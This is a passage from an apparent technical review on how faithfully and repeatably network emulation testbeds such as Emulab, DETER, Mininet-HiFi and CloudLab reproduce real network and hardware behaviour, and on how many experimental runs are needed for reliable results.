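This also explains the results when the attack traffic flowed in the opposite direction to the transfer. In ns-2, the attack did almost no harm because the links carried traffic both ways at full speed, the two directions had separate queues, and the simulated router never ran out of processing power. The sender could miss an occasional acknowledgement, but later ones covered the same data.

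On Emulab and DETER, the reverse attack clearly slowed the transfer. At the higher packet rate on Emulab, it did almost as much damage as the forward attack. The network card receiving the pulses took up so much of the router's time that the other cards had to wait, even though their traffic was going the other way.

Chertov and colleagues then replaced the DETER routers' normal software with Click and a polling driver, and the interference between the two directions largely disappeared. They had also moved to faster machines, which may explain part of the improvement, but the result fits their explanation.

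Both types of Cisco router were also vulnerable to reverse attacks, so the reverse effect was not just an emulation error. The harm to the Cisco routers depended heavily on the packet rate and the filters. In their vulnerability to reverse attacks, the PC routers with default settings resembled the Cisco routers more closely than the simulator or the carefully tuned Click routers did.

The PCs were less helpful for predicting the damage from a forward attack. Compared with the simulation, the attack was more damaging on the PC routers but much less damaging on the Cisco 3640 with its filters off. The 3640 dropped most of the attack packets in the queue where they arrived, before they could compete with the transfer for the outgoing link. A researcher using PC routers would therefore have overestimated the danger to the 3640 in this configuration. Turning the filters on made the attack much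 more damaging, so the router's model name alone isn't a precise enough description of what was tested.

### Defaults that the experiment file left out

Each platform also had buffers that researchers might not know about. By default, the network driver on a DETER machine could hold 256 packets in each direction, while Emulab's could hold 64. The simulated routers had a queue of 50 packets. A file that specified the same computers, links and delays on every platform would still produce routers with very different amounts of buffer space.

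Click made this problem easier to see because Chertov and colleagues could change its queue and the driver's buffer separately. A driver buffer of 256 packets with a Click queue of 50 gave much better speeds than a driver buffer of 80 with a Click queue of 250, though the total space was similar. Someone who adjusted only the Click queue would have missed the larger effect of the driver buffer.

Once the researchers knew this, they matched the hidden setting by giving the simulated routers a queue of 256 packets. The simulation then matched Click for pauses longer than 10 seconds, but not for shorter ones.

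Chertov and colleagues wrote that differences in default settings don't usually change the results of typical networking experiments much, but can change them dramatically when an attack overloads the system. Their measurements suggest that overload can also begin without an attack. When they ran nine ordinary file transfers at once, a load that researchers would hardly consider a stress test, the total speed was 91.6 Mbps on DETER with Click but only 45.29 Mbps on Emulab, where the routers were losing packets.

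The nine transfers were also much harder to disrupt than a single one, especially with pauses of more than 5 seconds. Chertov and colleagues had used one transfer in the main experiment to keep the comparison simple. Their results are therefore strong evidence that the platforms differ, but are of little use for estimating how much the attack would harm a busy network.

They mainly advised against applying results beyond the exact configuration tested. Chertov also tried to improve the simulator with a general router model, presented in his dissertation. Its settings are inferred from measurements of a real router, which takes a few hours. He checked the model against three types of Cisco router and one from Juniper. Their queues behaved very differently, so a simulation could not use one set of values for all four.

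### A more favourable verdict on Emulab

Perez-Garcia, Siaterlis and Masera (2012), at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in Italy, came to a more positive conclusion in *Designing Repeatable Experiments on an Emulab Testbed*. They sent traffic between two computers over an emulated 100 Mbps network, increasing the sending rate in steps up to 100 Mbps. They ran the whole test 20 times under each of three rules for choosing machines, and measured variation as the standard deviation divided by the average.

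| Choice of machines | Largest variation at any sending rate |
|---|---|
| The same PCs every time | 1.63% |
| Any PCs of one model | 3.52% |
| Any available PCs of two models | 4.98% |

Below 20 Mbps, the results were essentially the same whichever rule was used. Perez-Garcia and colleagues concluded that Emulab could support rigorous, repeatable experiments. However, they left the network in place between runs for the tests with the same PCs, but rebuilt it each time for the other two sets of tests. The 1.63% therefore doesn't measure how much the results would vary if somebody requested the same PCs again a month later.

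The emulated link was repeatable, but it was a poor imitation of a 100 Mbps link. Dummynet began dropping packets above 20 Mbps, and the receiver got no more than 30 Mbps even when the sender sent 100.

A default setting or a small queue may have caused the losses here too. The Dummynet queue for incoming traffic held only five packets. At 20 Mbps, about five packets of the size used in the test arrive every millisecond. If the delay node emptied its queue once per millisecond, the queue would start to overflow at almost exactly the rate where losses appeared. This is only a possible explanation, because Perez-Garcia and colleagues don't give the clock setting. They attribute the losses to Dummynet being unable to process all the packets.

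They also tested how accurately Emulab schedules events, using two 5-second bursts of traffic separated by a 20-second gap. Over 20 runs, the bursts averaged 4.94 and 4.86 seconds and the gap averaged 20.08 seconds, with standard deviations of no more than 63 milliseconds. This is good enough for most experiments that schedule events in seconds. It would have been far too imprecise for the attack study, whose pulses usually lasted 160 milliseconds, but Chertov and colleagues had written their own program to time them.

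Traffic generators, the programs that send test traffic, were a bigger risk. Perez-Garcia and colleagues ran four of them ten times each, with traffic that should have lasted 30 seconds. Three finished in almost exactly 30 seconds every time. TCPreplay, a popular tool for replaying recorded traffic, took 48.45 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 3.27 seconds. Its traffic differed from the original recording by up to 2 Mbps. TCPivo, a lesser-known tool, stayed within a few kilobits per second of the same recording. An experiment repeated on an identical network could therefore still go wrong because the traffic changed from run to run.

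In *On the Use of Emulab Testbeds for Scientifically Rigorous Experiments*, Siaterlis, Garcia and Genge (2013) extended this work to several testbeds. They found that Emulab experiments were repeatable and represented the qualitative behaviour of real systems, and they drew up guidelines for users on settings and limitations. In *Testing the Fidelity of an Emulab Testbed*, Garcia, Siaterlis and Masera (2010), from the same laboratory, had found that the exact numbers depended on the hardware.

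### How far the two verdicts conflict

Much of the disagreement comes from what each group compared. Perez-Garcia and colleagues mainly compared repeated runs on one testbed, while Chertov and colleagues compared results across platforms. Both groups can be right. DETER's ordinary transfer speed was highly repeatable, varying by less than 0.1%, but this didn't help researchers predict what would happen on Emulab or a Cisco router.

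The two groups also ran into problems under similar conditions. The Italian results were steady until packets started to be lost, and the platforms on the American testbeds diverged when the routers were overloaded. *High Fidelity DoS Experimentation*, a 2006 presentation by Chertov, Fahmy and Shroff, had said that simulators and emulators are accurate within certain operating ranges. The Italian results fit that description well.

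The two studies disagree about what Emulab is good for. Perez-Garcia and colleagues recommended emulation particularly for studies of security and resilience, because researchers need to expose systems to heavy loads and extreme conditions. The attack study by Chertov and colleagues shows that Emulab's own machinery is most likely to affect the result under those conditions. Chertov and colleagues have the stronger evidence, and the losses above 20 Mbps in the Italian tests support them.

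The claim about qualitative behaviour also needs some care, because whether the attack worked at all depended on the router and the traffic. PC routers correctly showed that a reverse attack could do harm, which the simulator missed. But with nine transfers on the Cisco 7000 routers, the attack did almost no damage, while on Emulab it nearly stopped a single transfer.

### Copying conditions from the Internet

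Even a delay node that works perfectly can imitate the wrong network if the researcher gives it unrealistic settings. Most experimenters chose delays and speeds by rough judgement and kept them constant. Ricci and colleagues suspected that researchers avoided emulation partly because they didn't know which features of real networks it got wrong, or which of those features mattered to their programs.

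*Rattan* (2025), which presents a newer emulator of Internet paths, still describes emulation as choosing which characteristics to reproduce and which to ignore.

Flexlab, which the Utah group presented in 2007, took its settings from measurements between PlanetLab machines on the live Internet. The simplest version measured each path and applied the values once, at the start of the experiment. A second version updated them during the experiment. The measurements stayed in a public database, so a researcher could replay the conditions from any recorded time.

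Network conditions could change faster than Flexlab measured them. Flexlab normally measured delays every 10 minutes and speeds about every two and a half hours. Ricci and colleagues tested some paths every 2 seconds for half an hour. On one path between two commercial Internet sites, the average delay shifted 20 times, and the median shift was 39%. Measurements every 20 seconds would have caught only two of these shifts. Measuring much more often could also cause errors, because the test traffic would interfere with the network.

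The most advanced version of Flexlab therefore used the program under test to decide what to measure:

1. The program ran on Emulab machines, and a monitor recorded when it tried to send data and how much.
2. Software on matching PlanetLab machines sent the same amounts of meaningless data over the Internet at nearly the same time.
3. Flexlab measured the speed, delay and queueing that this data experienced.
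4. It applied those values to the delay nodes, which shaped the real program's traffic.

Ricci and colleagues tested this by running the same programs on PlanetLab and Flexlab at once. A simple speed test averaged 2.30 Mbps on PlanetLab and 2.41 on Flexlab. More surprisingly, over six runs the file-sharing program BitTorrent downloaded at an average of 5.78 Mbps on Flexlab but only 2.27 on PlanetLab, where it used the actual Internet.

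The researchers suspected that PlanetLab's overloaded machines were slowing BitTorrent down, so they repeated the test with at least a quarter of each PlanetLab machine's processor reserved for the program. Over five runs, BitTorrent then averaged 5.44 Mbps on Flexlab and 5.24 Mbps on PlanetLab, a difference of only 4%. PlanetLab had real Internet conditions, but its overloaded machines had distorted the earlier result. For a program that needed a lot of processing power, Flexlab was probably closer to what a user with an ordinary, less busy computer would have experienced.

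This is still not a complete validation. Ricci and colleagues acknowledged that they had no known correct answer to compare against, because PlanetLab, the Internet and Flexlab could each add errors. Flexlab was also less repeatable in this mode, since every run depended on the state of the Internet at that moment. The version that replayed stored measurements was easier to repeat but less accurate. In a BitTorrent test where the researchers expected about 6.3 Mbps, it gave averages of 5.1, 10.7 or 12.5 Mbps depending on what they assumed about shared links. Downloads that pass through the same bottleneck compete for its capacity, but measuring each path separately can't reveal this.

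People also made a mistake when they used link emulators to imitate a whole Internet path. Sanaga, Duerig and colleagues (2009) pointed out in *Modeling and Emulation of Internet Paths* that measurements show how much capacity is available to a new user, whereas a delay node sets the capacity of the whole link. On the real path, other people's traffic uses the rest of the capacity.

Their example is a path with a minimum round trip of 50 milliseconds and a bottleneck of 43 Mbps, of which 4.3 Mbps is free. The queue in each direction holds 64 kilobytes. At 43 Mbps, each full queue empties in about 12 milliseconds, so the round trip can reach 74 milliseconds. If the researcher sets the emulated link to the measured 4.3 Mbps, each queue takes 120 milliseconds to empty, and the round trip can reach 290 milliseconds. Shrinking the queues to a tenth of their size would fix the delay, but each would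 then hold only about four full-size packets, and a small burst would overflow it.

Sanaga and colleagues instead kept the emulated link at its full capacity and filled the unavailable part with artificial background traffic, which preserves the speed and the delay. They cited a survey of distributed systems research in which nearly a third of the papers used a single link to represent a whole path.

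## Running many virtual hosts on few machines

In the denial-of-service study and the Italian traffic tests, every host and router had its own PC. Emulab often had too few free PCs for this, so it rejected even many small experiments. Over the eight years of requests that Hermenier and Ricci studied, more than 90% of the testbed was often in use. Delay nodes made the shortage worse, taking up 10% to 40% of the nodes in experiments with up to 50 nodes.

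Only 4% of the requested networks had 100 nodes or more, but 14% of the 477 projects requested at least one that big. Hermenier and Ricci think these projects ran many small experiments to prepare for a few large ones.

Researchers could work around the shortage of machines by multiplexing, which means running several virtual hosts on each PC. An experiment with ten virtual hosts per PC needs a tenth of the machines, so Emulab accepted multiplexed experiments much more often, and they could have more nodes than the testbed had machines. Only 5% of experiments used multiplexing, but they accounted for 31% of all nodes requested because a fifth of them had at least 200 nodes. Most users avoided multiplexing because they wanted high fidelity and direct access to the hardware.

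Hermenier and Ricci also tested whether different hardware would help. They replayed 14,873 requests on simulated testbeds that each cost about $500,000, assuming every experiment lasted 24 hours. Most Emulab machines had four network connections for experiments, but most requested nodes used only one. Giving 60% of the machines two connections instead of four let the same budget cover 148 machines rather than 130 and shortened the queue from 1,564 days to 1,394.

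Building the same testbed from small, cheap switches paid for 186 machines and cut the queue to 996 days, but the testbed could not run about 1% of the requests, including local networks of more than 30 nodes. Hermenier and Ricci estimated that hosting these hardest 1% cost about $761 per experiment, compared with $34 for the rest, though they called the figures illustrative. They also found that 57 of the refusals were unnecessary because Emulab's solver had missed a workable placement.

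### Emulab's virtual hosts

In *Large-scale Virtualization in the Emulab Network Testbed*, Hibler, Ricci and colleagues (2008) described how Emulab multiplexed experiments and argued that many didn't need a whole PC per host. A file-sharing program may need hundreds of hosts that each do very little, and students or developers who are still fixing bugs can often tolerate inaccurate performance.

Emulab's virtual hosts used FreeBSD jails, which confine a group of programs to their own files and network addresses. All the jails on a PC run on one copy of the operating system. This takes much less memory than giving each host a complete virtual machine, but it separates the hosts less completely.

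| Separate for each virtual host | Shared by all virtual hosts on the PC |
|---|---|
| Files, on a virtual disk | The physical disk and its speed |
| Programs and a restricted administrator account | The operating system, processor and memory |
| Network interfaces, addresses and routing table | The physical network cards |

One busy virtual host could therefore take processor time from the others on its PC or slow their disk access. Emulab never put two experiments on the same PC, so researchers could slow down only their own experiments this way.

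If two virtual hosts are on the same PC, an ordinary operating system treats both addresses as local and delivers packets directly between them, skipping every emulated link and router on the path. Hibler and colleagues gave each virtual host its own interfaces and routing table so that packets had to take the intended path, even if that path left the PC and came back.

Researchers could set how tightly the solver packed the hosts. The simplest way was to give each PC a number of slots, such as 20, and let a demanding server occupy several. A more precise way was to state how much processor time and memory each host needed. The solver put neighbouring hosts on the same PC where possible, because the link between them then used no cables or switch capacity.

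Larger networks also took longer to place. With 1,000 virtual hosts, the solver needed 6,560 seconds, or nearly two hours. Hibler and colleagues reduced this to 200 seconds by first grouping hosts that would probably end up together, though the resulting placements were slightly worse. With this and other changes, Emulab could reliably start experiments with at least 2,000 nodes, up from about 100.

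Multiplexing also weakened the protection from admission control. The solver used to reserve the full speed of every link, but for multiplexed experiments it could reserve just enough for the traffic the researcher expected. This fit far more hosts onto the testbed, but the reservation was too small if the researcher's estimate was too low.

### Finding overloads and repacking

Emulab could refine these estimates automatically, provided the researcher had automated the experiment:

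1. If there are enough machines, Emulab gives every host its own PC and runs a typical workload.
2. It records processor use, memory, disk activity, interrupts and network traffic.
3. The solver packs the hosts onto fewer PCs using these measurements, and Emulab runs the workload again.
4. If any PC is overloaded, Emulab adjusts the estimates and repacks the hosts. It repeats this until a run shows no overload.

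Hibler and colleagues tested the method with 69 clients that repeatedly downloaded a 64-kilobyte file from a web server. The clients' links imitated cable, DSL and telephone modems. The network had 74 nodes, including routers.

| Placement | Cable response time | DSL response time | Telephone response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 PCs | 0.84 s | 0.43 s | 10.67 s |
| 7 PCs, first attempt | 0.91 s | 0.53 s | 10.77 s |
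| 7 PCs, after repacking | 0.84 s | 0.43 s | 10.70 s |

On the first attempt, the server shared a PC with several clients and ran short of processor time. DSL clients waited 23% longer, while telephone clients waited only 1% longer because their slow links hid the problem. After Emulab raised its estimates of processor and memory use by 20%, the solver separated the server from the clients, and the experiment gave almost the same results as before on less than a tenth of the machines.

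Other tests showed that accurate link speeds did not guarantee accurate results. Hibler and colleagues put up to ten pairs of hosts on one PC, joined each pair with a 1.5 Mbps link, and found that every link's measured speed was within 1 kbps of the correct value. When they ran a file-sharing program with 60 clients, putting 10 clients on each PC gave the same results as using separate machines. With 15 or 20 per PC, the total download speed peaked later and at a lower level because some of the PCs' disks were busy all the time.

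That overload was easy to detect, but short delays were harder. In another test, a server streamed video and audio to 20 clients at 100 kilobits per second each. With separate PCs, the longest gap between video packets was 91 milliseconds. With everything on two PCs, it was 470 milliseconds, enough to interrupt a video unless the player had already stored some of it. The streams added up to only about 2 Mbps, so the delays were hard to predict from average network use. Hibler and colleagues fixed the problem by setting the solver to reserve far more bandwidth than the streams needed. This spread the hosts over six PCs and cut the longest gap to 92 milliseconds.

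By default, Emulab averaged its measurements over one second, so a pause of half a second could go unnoticed. Researchers could shorten the averaging period or write their own test to check whether the program was performing normally. Hibler and colleagues acknowledged that their system could not guarantee the timing of events and that they had not yet evaluated packet timing thoroughly.

A test like that needs a reliable result to compare against, which is hard to get for a network too large to run without multiplexing. For a BitTorrent experiment with 310 nodes on 74 PCs, Hibler and colleagues estimated the clients' needs from a smaller network. They gave each router and the machine with the original file its own PC, because the load on those would grow with the network. The extrapolation was sensible, but nobody could check the full-size result against a run on 310 separate machines.

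### Different levels of detail in one experiment

DETER's developers extended multiplexing by letting researchers choose a different level of detail for each part of a network. One host could be a whole PC, another a full virtual machine with its own operating system, and another a lighter virtual host or even a single process. In a worm study, for example, a few machines might need a complete copy of the vulnerable system, while thousands of others only have to receive a packet and start sending their own.

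DETER's developers called these units containers, and later regretted the name. Today "container" usually means a lightweight package of software that shares its host's operating system, but something similar was only one of the options in DETER's system.

The researcher has to know beforehand which details matter. *Scaling Network Security Experiments* presents a related framework for choosing how to represent each node based on the researcher's fidelity requirements. One of its case studies, on how worms affect Internet routing, shows how easily someone could choose wrongly. When the Slammer worm spread, networks withdrew more of the routes they had advertised to each other. A possible cause was the worm's traffic to addresses that didn't exist, which made routers send many requests to find them. A researcher who modelled the infected computers in detail but simplified the routers would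 have missed this possible cause.

Mistakes of this kind are also hard to notice afterwards. In *The DETER Project*, the testbed's staff acknowledged that users found it hard to verify that an experiment behaved as intended, and even harder to trace an emulation error to its source.

### Mininet-HiFi checks the timing

Mininet is a free program that creates a whole network of virtual hosts, switches and links on a single Linux computer. A researcher can run it on a laptop without applying for access to a testbed. On Mininet's overview page, its developers promise correct behaviour, but correct performance only "to the extent supported by your hardware". If the computer can't keep up, programs still run and packets still arrive, but the packets may be late.

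*Reproducible Network Experiments Using Container-Based Emulation* (Handigol, Heller and colleagues, 2012) presented Mininet-HiFi, a version of Mininet that addresses this problem. It runs hosts as modern containers and limits each host's processor time and each link's data rate, so a busy host can't take its neighbours' share. Emulab's jails had no such limit on processor time.

Limits alone don't guarantee good timing, because the hosts still take turns on a few processor cores. A full-size packet should leave a busy 100 Mbps link every 120 microseconds, and a busy 1 Gbps link every 12 microseconds. If Linux is running something else when a packet is due, the packet leaves late, even if every host gets its fair share of the processor over a second.

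Mininet-HiFi therefore records network events during each run and checks them for signs of this. In his dissertation, *Reproducible Network Research with High-Fidelity Emulation*, Heller (2013) based the checks on what he called network invariants, which are properties that a correctly emulated network should always have, whatever program is running on it. For example, a wired link should have a constant delay, and a queue should have a fixed capacity. If a link has a delay of 1 millisecond but the log shows some packets taking 1.4, the researcher knows that the emulator added 0.4 milliseconds, even without knowing what the experiment's result should be. If the errors are large enough to affect the result, the researcher should discard the run and use a faster computer or a smaller or slower network.

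Handigol and colleagues tested Mininet-HiFi by reproducing important results from earlier research on DCTCP, Hedera and how much buffer space a router needs. DCTCP is a version of TCP for data centres that keeps queues short, and Hedera spreads large transfers over several paths so that they don't all compete for the same link. These tests are demanding because the results depend on how queues fill and empty.

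They then had 37 students at Stanford University try to replicate published results of their own choice with Mininet-HiFi. Handigol and colleagues counted 16 replicated results, and Heller put the number attempted at 18, so two attempts seem to have failed. That is a high success rate for a class project, but it probably overstates how well Mininet-HiFi would do on networking research in general, because students could avoid papers that needed very fast links or special equipment. The Open Networking Foundation, an industry group that promotes programmable networks, later reported that more than 80 published results had been reproduced with Mininet.

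Other people can also rerun these experiments without access to a particular testbed. Bonaventure (2012), who wasn't involved in the work, noted in the blog post *Mininet* that a single script could repeat each result in the paper by Handigol and colleagues on a rented Amazon server. The timing checks are more useful on rented servers, because a second researcher may get a slower machine than the first.

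Emulation on one computer has problems besides a lack of processing power. *On the Fidelity of Network Experiments Using Single Machine Emulation* (2015), from Bell Labs, warns that Linux's networking software can produce wrong results if the researcher doesn't configure it properly. Very large networks need several computers, which also compete for the real network between them. *Delay-based Fidelity Monitoring of Distributed Network Emulation* (2023) extends fidelity monitoring to this case by using packet delays.

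### Slowing the hosts' clocks

Another way to cope with too little processing power is to run the experiment more slowly and slow the hosts' clocks to match. Hibler and colleagues compared their system with DieCast, which slows each virtual machine's clock by a factor equal to the number of virtual machines on the computer.

With ten hosts on one computer, each host's clock runs at a tenth of normal speed. In ten real seconds, a host gets one second of processor time and its clock advances by one second, so it seems to have the whole processor. Similarly, if the hosts share a 100 Mbps network card equally, each can send 10 megabits in a real second, which is 100 Mbps by its own clock. The emulator has to stretch delays to match, so it holds packets on a 20-millisecond link for 200 real milliseconds.

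At a tenfold slowdown, a 250-second experiment like those in the denial-of-service study would take about 42 minutes. Hibler and colleagues pointed out that this doesn't make a shared testbed any more efficient, because one machine running for ten times as long uses as much machine time as ten machines. The technique is more useful to someone who has few computers but can wait. It doesn't reduce the memory needed either, since all ten hosts need theirs at once.

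Slower clocks also don't solve the problem of hosts taking turns. Suppose two hosts should each send a packet at the same moment, but Linux runs one for a few milliseconds before the other. The second packet will have a later timestamp in the log, because both hosts read the same physical clock. Yan and Jin addressed this in *A Lightweight Container-based Virtual Time System for Software-defined Network Emulation* (2016) by giving each container its own clock. Chen, Hu and Jin (2023) found timing errors in Mininet networks that used programmable software switches, and added virtual clocks to improve accuracy.

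Like Emulab's checkpoints, slowing a host's clock works properly only if the network is closed. If an outside server takes 50 milliseconds to reply, a host whose clock runs at a tenth of normal speed will measure 5 milliseconds.

### Assuming fidelity or measuring it

Emulab used admission control to protect fidelity before an experiment began. Once Emulab accepted a request, the researcher could reasonably assume that the testbed would not interfere, but Emulab didn't check this during every run. Multiplexing made the assumption much less safe, so Hibler and colleagues had Emulab watch for overloaded machines and warn the researcher. Overload is a sign that the results may be wrong but doesn't show by how much, whereas Mininet-HiFi measures the timing error itself.

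This difference matters for errors like the extra millisecond that Emulab's delay node added to each round trip. Repeated trials could not reveal it, but comparing each packet's delay with the requested delay would have exposed it in the first run.

The same check would probably not have revealed the problem in the denial-of-service study, because the link delays could have been correct even while the PC routers ran out of processing power. Researchers can use a timing check to find out whether the emulator built the network they asked for, but they still have to work out whether that network is right for their experiment.

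Checking the links in the requested network covers only part of the experiment. In the file-sharing test, the problem was the disks, which could have slowed the downloads even if every packet had crossed its link on time. A researcher who packs many hosts onto one computer therefore needs to monitor processors, memory and disks as well as packet timing.

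## Differences between machines of the same model

An experiment can give different results on two machines of the same model, even when every host has its own PC and none is overloaded. A disk image gives both machines the same software, but their processors, memory and disks still differ slightly, and their firmware and place in the network may differ too. In the Italian tests on Emulab, the largest variation was about twice as high when runs could use any PCs of one model as when they used the same PCs every time.

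### Why the same software runs at different speeds

Manufacturing isn't perfectly uniform, so some processors of a given model need more power than others to run at the same speed. Under a heavy load, they reach their power limit sooner and slow down. In *ClusterBench*, Ujeniya, Eitzinger and colleagues (2026) repeated a processor-heavy calculation for over a year on 992 machines with the same specification. Results varied by up to 5% across all the machines, but by less than 1% on each of the two machines they examined individually. One of those two drew more power and was slightly slower. The machines belong to a German computing centre rather than a testbed, but testbeds use similar processors.

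Even two processors in the same computer can perform differently. Duplyakin, Uta and colleagues, in *On Studying CPU Performance of CloudLab Hardware*, compared the two supposedly identical processors in each of CloudLab's dual-processor servers. Most tests gave nearly the same results on both. In one test, though, the first processor sometimes finished up to 15% faster, and the second never did.

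Memory layout can matter far more. In *Taming Performance Variability* (2018), Maricq, Duplyakin and colleagues found that one type of CloudLab server could move only about 12 gigabytes per second to and from memory, while an older type could move 36. The newer servers had extra memory modules on some of their channels, the paths between memory and processor, and the test's data seemed to end up mostly on one channel. Removing the extra modules from one server fixed the problem. Running a certain other test first could also triple the speed until the next reboot, probably by changing where the data went in memory. Two researchers with the same machine and disk image could therefore get very different results, depending on what they ran first.

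Solid-state drives keep a history that reloading a disk image doesn't erase. Maricq and colleagues tested one drive for several months and saw its write speed rise and fall in a regular pattern, even though they had the drive discard its old data before each test. They suspected that the drive delayed part of this clean-up. One experiment could therefore affect another weeks later, despite several reboots.

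A machine's place in the network also makes a difference. Some servers in the study shared a rack with the machine that received their test traffic, while traffic from the others took three or four hops.

CloudLab's users still run into such differences. In *Experiment Network Issues with c6525-25g Nodes* (2026), a thread on the testbed's mailing list, one respondent warned that machines of the same type, with the same operating system and on the same switch, could still be doing considerably different things. Another user, John Ousterhout, reported considerable variation in network performance on every cluster, though this was his own experience rather than a systematic measurement.

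### Nearly 900,000 measurements on CloudLab

Maricq and colleagues ran their study from May 2017 to April 2018. Every six to eight hours, a script picked three to five free servers at each of CloudLab's three main sites, starting with any it had never tested. It tested 835 of the 1,018 servers, which came in six models, and collected 892,964 results. CloudLab gives each user whole machines, so other people's programs couldn't slow the tests down.

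The main memory test, STREAM, copies large blocks of data and does simple arithmetic on them. The program fio read and wrote small blocks on the disks, in sequence and at random. The researchers measured network delay with ping and speed with iperf3. They kept the main software versions fixed and ended the study just before CloudLab released disk images with fixes for Spectre and Meltdown, two processor security flaws, because the fixes affect performance.

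They then calculated the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean for 70 combinations of test and server model.

| Test | Standard deviation as a share of the mean |
|---|---|
| Network delay | 16.9% to 29.2% |
| Memory speed on one model | 14.5% to 16.0% |
| Most other disk and memory tests | 0.3% to 9.0% |
| Network speed | Under 0.1% |

Even in the most variable case, the standard deviation of network delay was only 7.7 microseconds, on a mean of 26.3, so the variation was large relative to the mean but small in absolute terms. Nobody found a clear cause for the memory results.

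These percentages combine differences between machines with differences between runs on the same machine, so they don't show how much each contributed. Half the servers had about eight or fewer runs. The German measurements separate the two better, at least for processors.

Maricq and colleagues had also removed outlier machines before calculating the percentages. They compared each server's results on several disk and memory tests with those of all other servers of its model, and scored the difference with a statistical measure called maximum mean discrepancy. Servers that were consistently a little slow scored higher than those with one odd result. The researchers removed the server with the highest score, recalculated the other scores and repeated the process. Most of the improvement came from removing two to seven servers of each model, about 2% of the total.

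### Choosing the number of runs

Researchers often report a mean and standard deviation, which can be misleading if the results don't follow a bell curve. Suppose a link can carry at most 100 Mbps, and nine downloads reach 100 while one reaches only 50. The mean is 95, which matches none of the downloads, and the standard deviation is about 16. On a bell curve, about 95% of results lie within two standard deviations of the mean, but here that range would extend to about 127 Mbps, which is more than the link can carry.

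Performance results often don't follow a bell curve, because hardware has a maximum speed but can be slow for many reasons. Across servers, 710 of the 713 combinations that Maricq and colleagues checked failed a test for a normal distribution. Some solid-state drives gave two separate clusters of results, so the mean could fall in the gap between them.

The researchers therefore recommend reporting the median with a 95% confidence interval. If many people repeated the experiment and calculated such an interval, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true median. To find it, a researcher sorts the n results from lowest to highest and takes the values at two positions:

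lower position = (n − 1.96√n) / 2, rounded down

upper position = 1 + (n + 1.96√n) / 2, rounded up

For 25 runs, the formulas give 7.6 and 18.4, so the interval goes from the 7th result to the 19th. For 10 runs, it covers the full range of results. For 5 runs, the lower position is zero, but there is no result at that position, and even the full range has only a 93.75% chance of containing the true median. Yet according to *Is Big Data Performance Reproducible in Modern Cloud Networks?* (2019), most cloud computing papers that reported repeating their experiments used only 3, 5 or 10 repetitions.

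Maricq and colleagues built a tool called CONFIRM to estimate how many runs an experiment needs. It uses existing results from a similar test:

1. It draws 10 of the existing results at random and calculates the confidence interval.
2. It does this 200 times and averages the lower and upper ends of the intervals.
3. It repeats the process with larger and larger groups until both averages are within 1% of the median.

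For example, suppose a researcher already has 99 download times, spread evenly from 97.55 to 102.45 seconds. The median is 100 seconds, so the interval has to fit between 99 and 101. On average, the draws would give these intervals:

| Runs in each group | Positions used | Average interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1st and 10th | 97.95 to 102.05 s |
| 25 | 7th and 19th | 98.85 to 101.15 s |
| 31 | 10th and 22nd | 99.06 to 100.94 s |

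A researcher should plan about 30 runs, though the number needed on CloudLab varied widely. One test of random disk reads needed 12 runs on the Wisconsin disks but 121 on slower disks at Clemson. A variant that sent the Clemson disks one request at a time needed 670 runs.

A single outlier machine can also increase the number of runs an experiment needs. In one memory test on nine servers, 10 runs were enough. When Maricq and colleagues added an outlier as the tenth server, the estimate rose to 58.

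CONFIRM gives only a starting estimate. A complete application may vary more or less than a simple disk or memory test, so researchers still have to calculate the confidence interval from their own results. The method also assumes that runs don't affect one another and that the machines don't change during the experiment.

### Changes over time and between runs

Duplyakin, Uta and colleagues (2020), in *In Datacenter Performance, The Only Constant Is Change*, extended the CloudLab measurements to February 2020. They searched 6.9 million results from over 1,600 machines for points where performance shifted and stayed at a new level. They found between 583 and 2,439 such shifts, depending on the sensitivity of the search, and traced several of the largest groups of shifts to changes by CloudLab's staff.

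| Change | Server model | Average effect |
|---|---|---|
| New operating system version, August 2018 | c6320 | Memory 2.7% slower |
| Update to the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, July 2019 | c6320 | Calculations took 1.4% longer, memory 1.7% slower |
| New firmware settings, November 2019 | xl170 | Calculations took 3.1% less time, memory 6.0% faster |

The new operating system slowed memory by only 0.2% on another model, so researchers can't apply one correction to every machine. Keeping an old disk image avoids only the first two changes. Duplyakin and colleagues also mention ageing hardware, but none of the changes they traced came from ageing.

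Maricq and colleagues reported in 2018 that nearly all the combinations they checked were stable over time, but a later paper describes their study as showing that most results were unstable. Maricq and colleagues are more likely to be right about their own data, and stability is plausible because they kept the software fixed.

Results can also change within a single session, depending on the order of the tests. Duplyakin, Ramesh and colleagues (2023), in *Avoiding the Ordering Trap in Systems Performance Measurement*, ran memory and processor tests on over 1,700 CloudLab servers. They rebooted each server with a fresh operating system, then ran the tests in either a fixed or a random order. For 72% of the 1,880 combinations of test and hardware, the confidence intervals for the two orders didn't overlap. The results differed by an average of 8% for memory tests and 7.3% for processor tests.

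The researchers concluded that test order could change a study's findings in those cases. An order effect that slows both systems equally won't change which one is faster, so this doesn't mean that 72% of comparisons between systems are wrong. The risk is greater if a researcher always tests the old system before the new one. Of 56 recent papers that Duplyakin and colleagues checked, only four stated the order of their tests, and none of the papers' artifacts used a random order.

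### What the remedies cost

A researcher can reserve the same machines for every run. Chameleon, another shared testbed, makes this easier by treating each machine as distinct. According to Chameleon (2026), users get detailed hardware information, an availability calendar and advance reservations. But *StorRep* (2026), which presents storage experiments on Chameleon, reports that users often find all the storage machines reserved. It offers a fallback on ordinary machines, where the experiment shares a disk with the operating system and so loses its protection from interference. On CloudLab, long experiments also kept some servers busy for months. Even when a machine is available, reserving it doesn't prevent it from changing, and a reservation doesn't help once the machine has broken.

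Publishing machine identities takes almost no effort. Ricci, Wong and colleagues argue in *Apt* that getting the same result often requires a detailed record of the exact hardware, as well as working software. If the testbed also publishes its measurements, as CloudLab does, a second team can check whether the original machine was typical, but it can't rerun the experiment on that machine if the testbed has scrapped it. Bajpai and colleagues advise authors to report how many times they repeated an experiment and how they chose that number.

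Retiring outliers helps every user, including those who never think about variation. However, the testbed must repair or lose about 2% of its servers and keep testing the rest. One round of tests on a CloudLab server took between half an hour and five hours. Removing outliers also makes the testbed somewhat less realistic, because real data centres have slow machines too. A system that works well only when every server is equally fast could pass its tests on such a testbed and then perform poorly in a real data centre.

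Randomising across machines makes results more variable, so the researcher needs more runs to get a narrow confidence interval. It also takes more machines, but the results then apply to the hardware model and not just to one machine.

### Repeatable on one machine only

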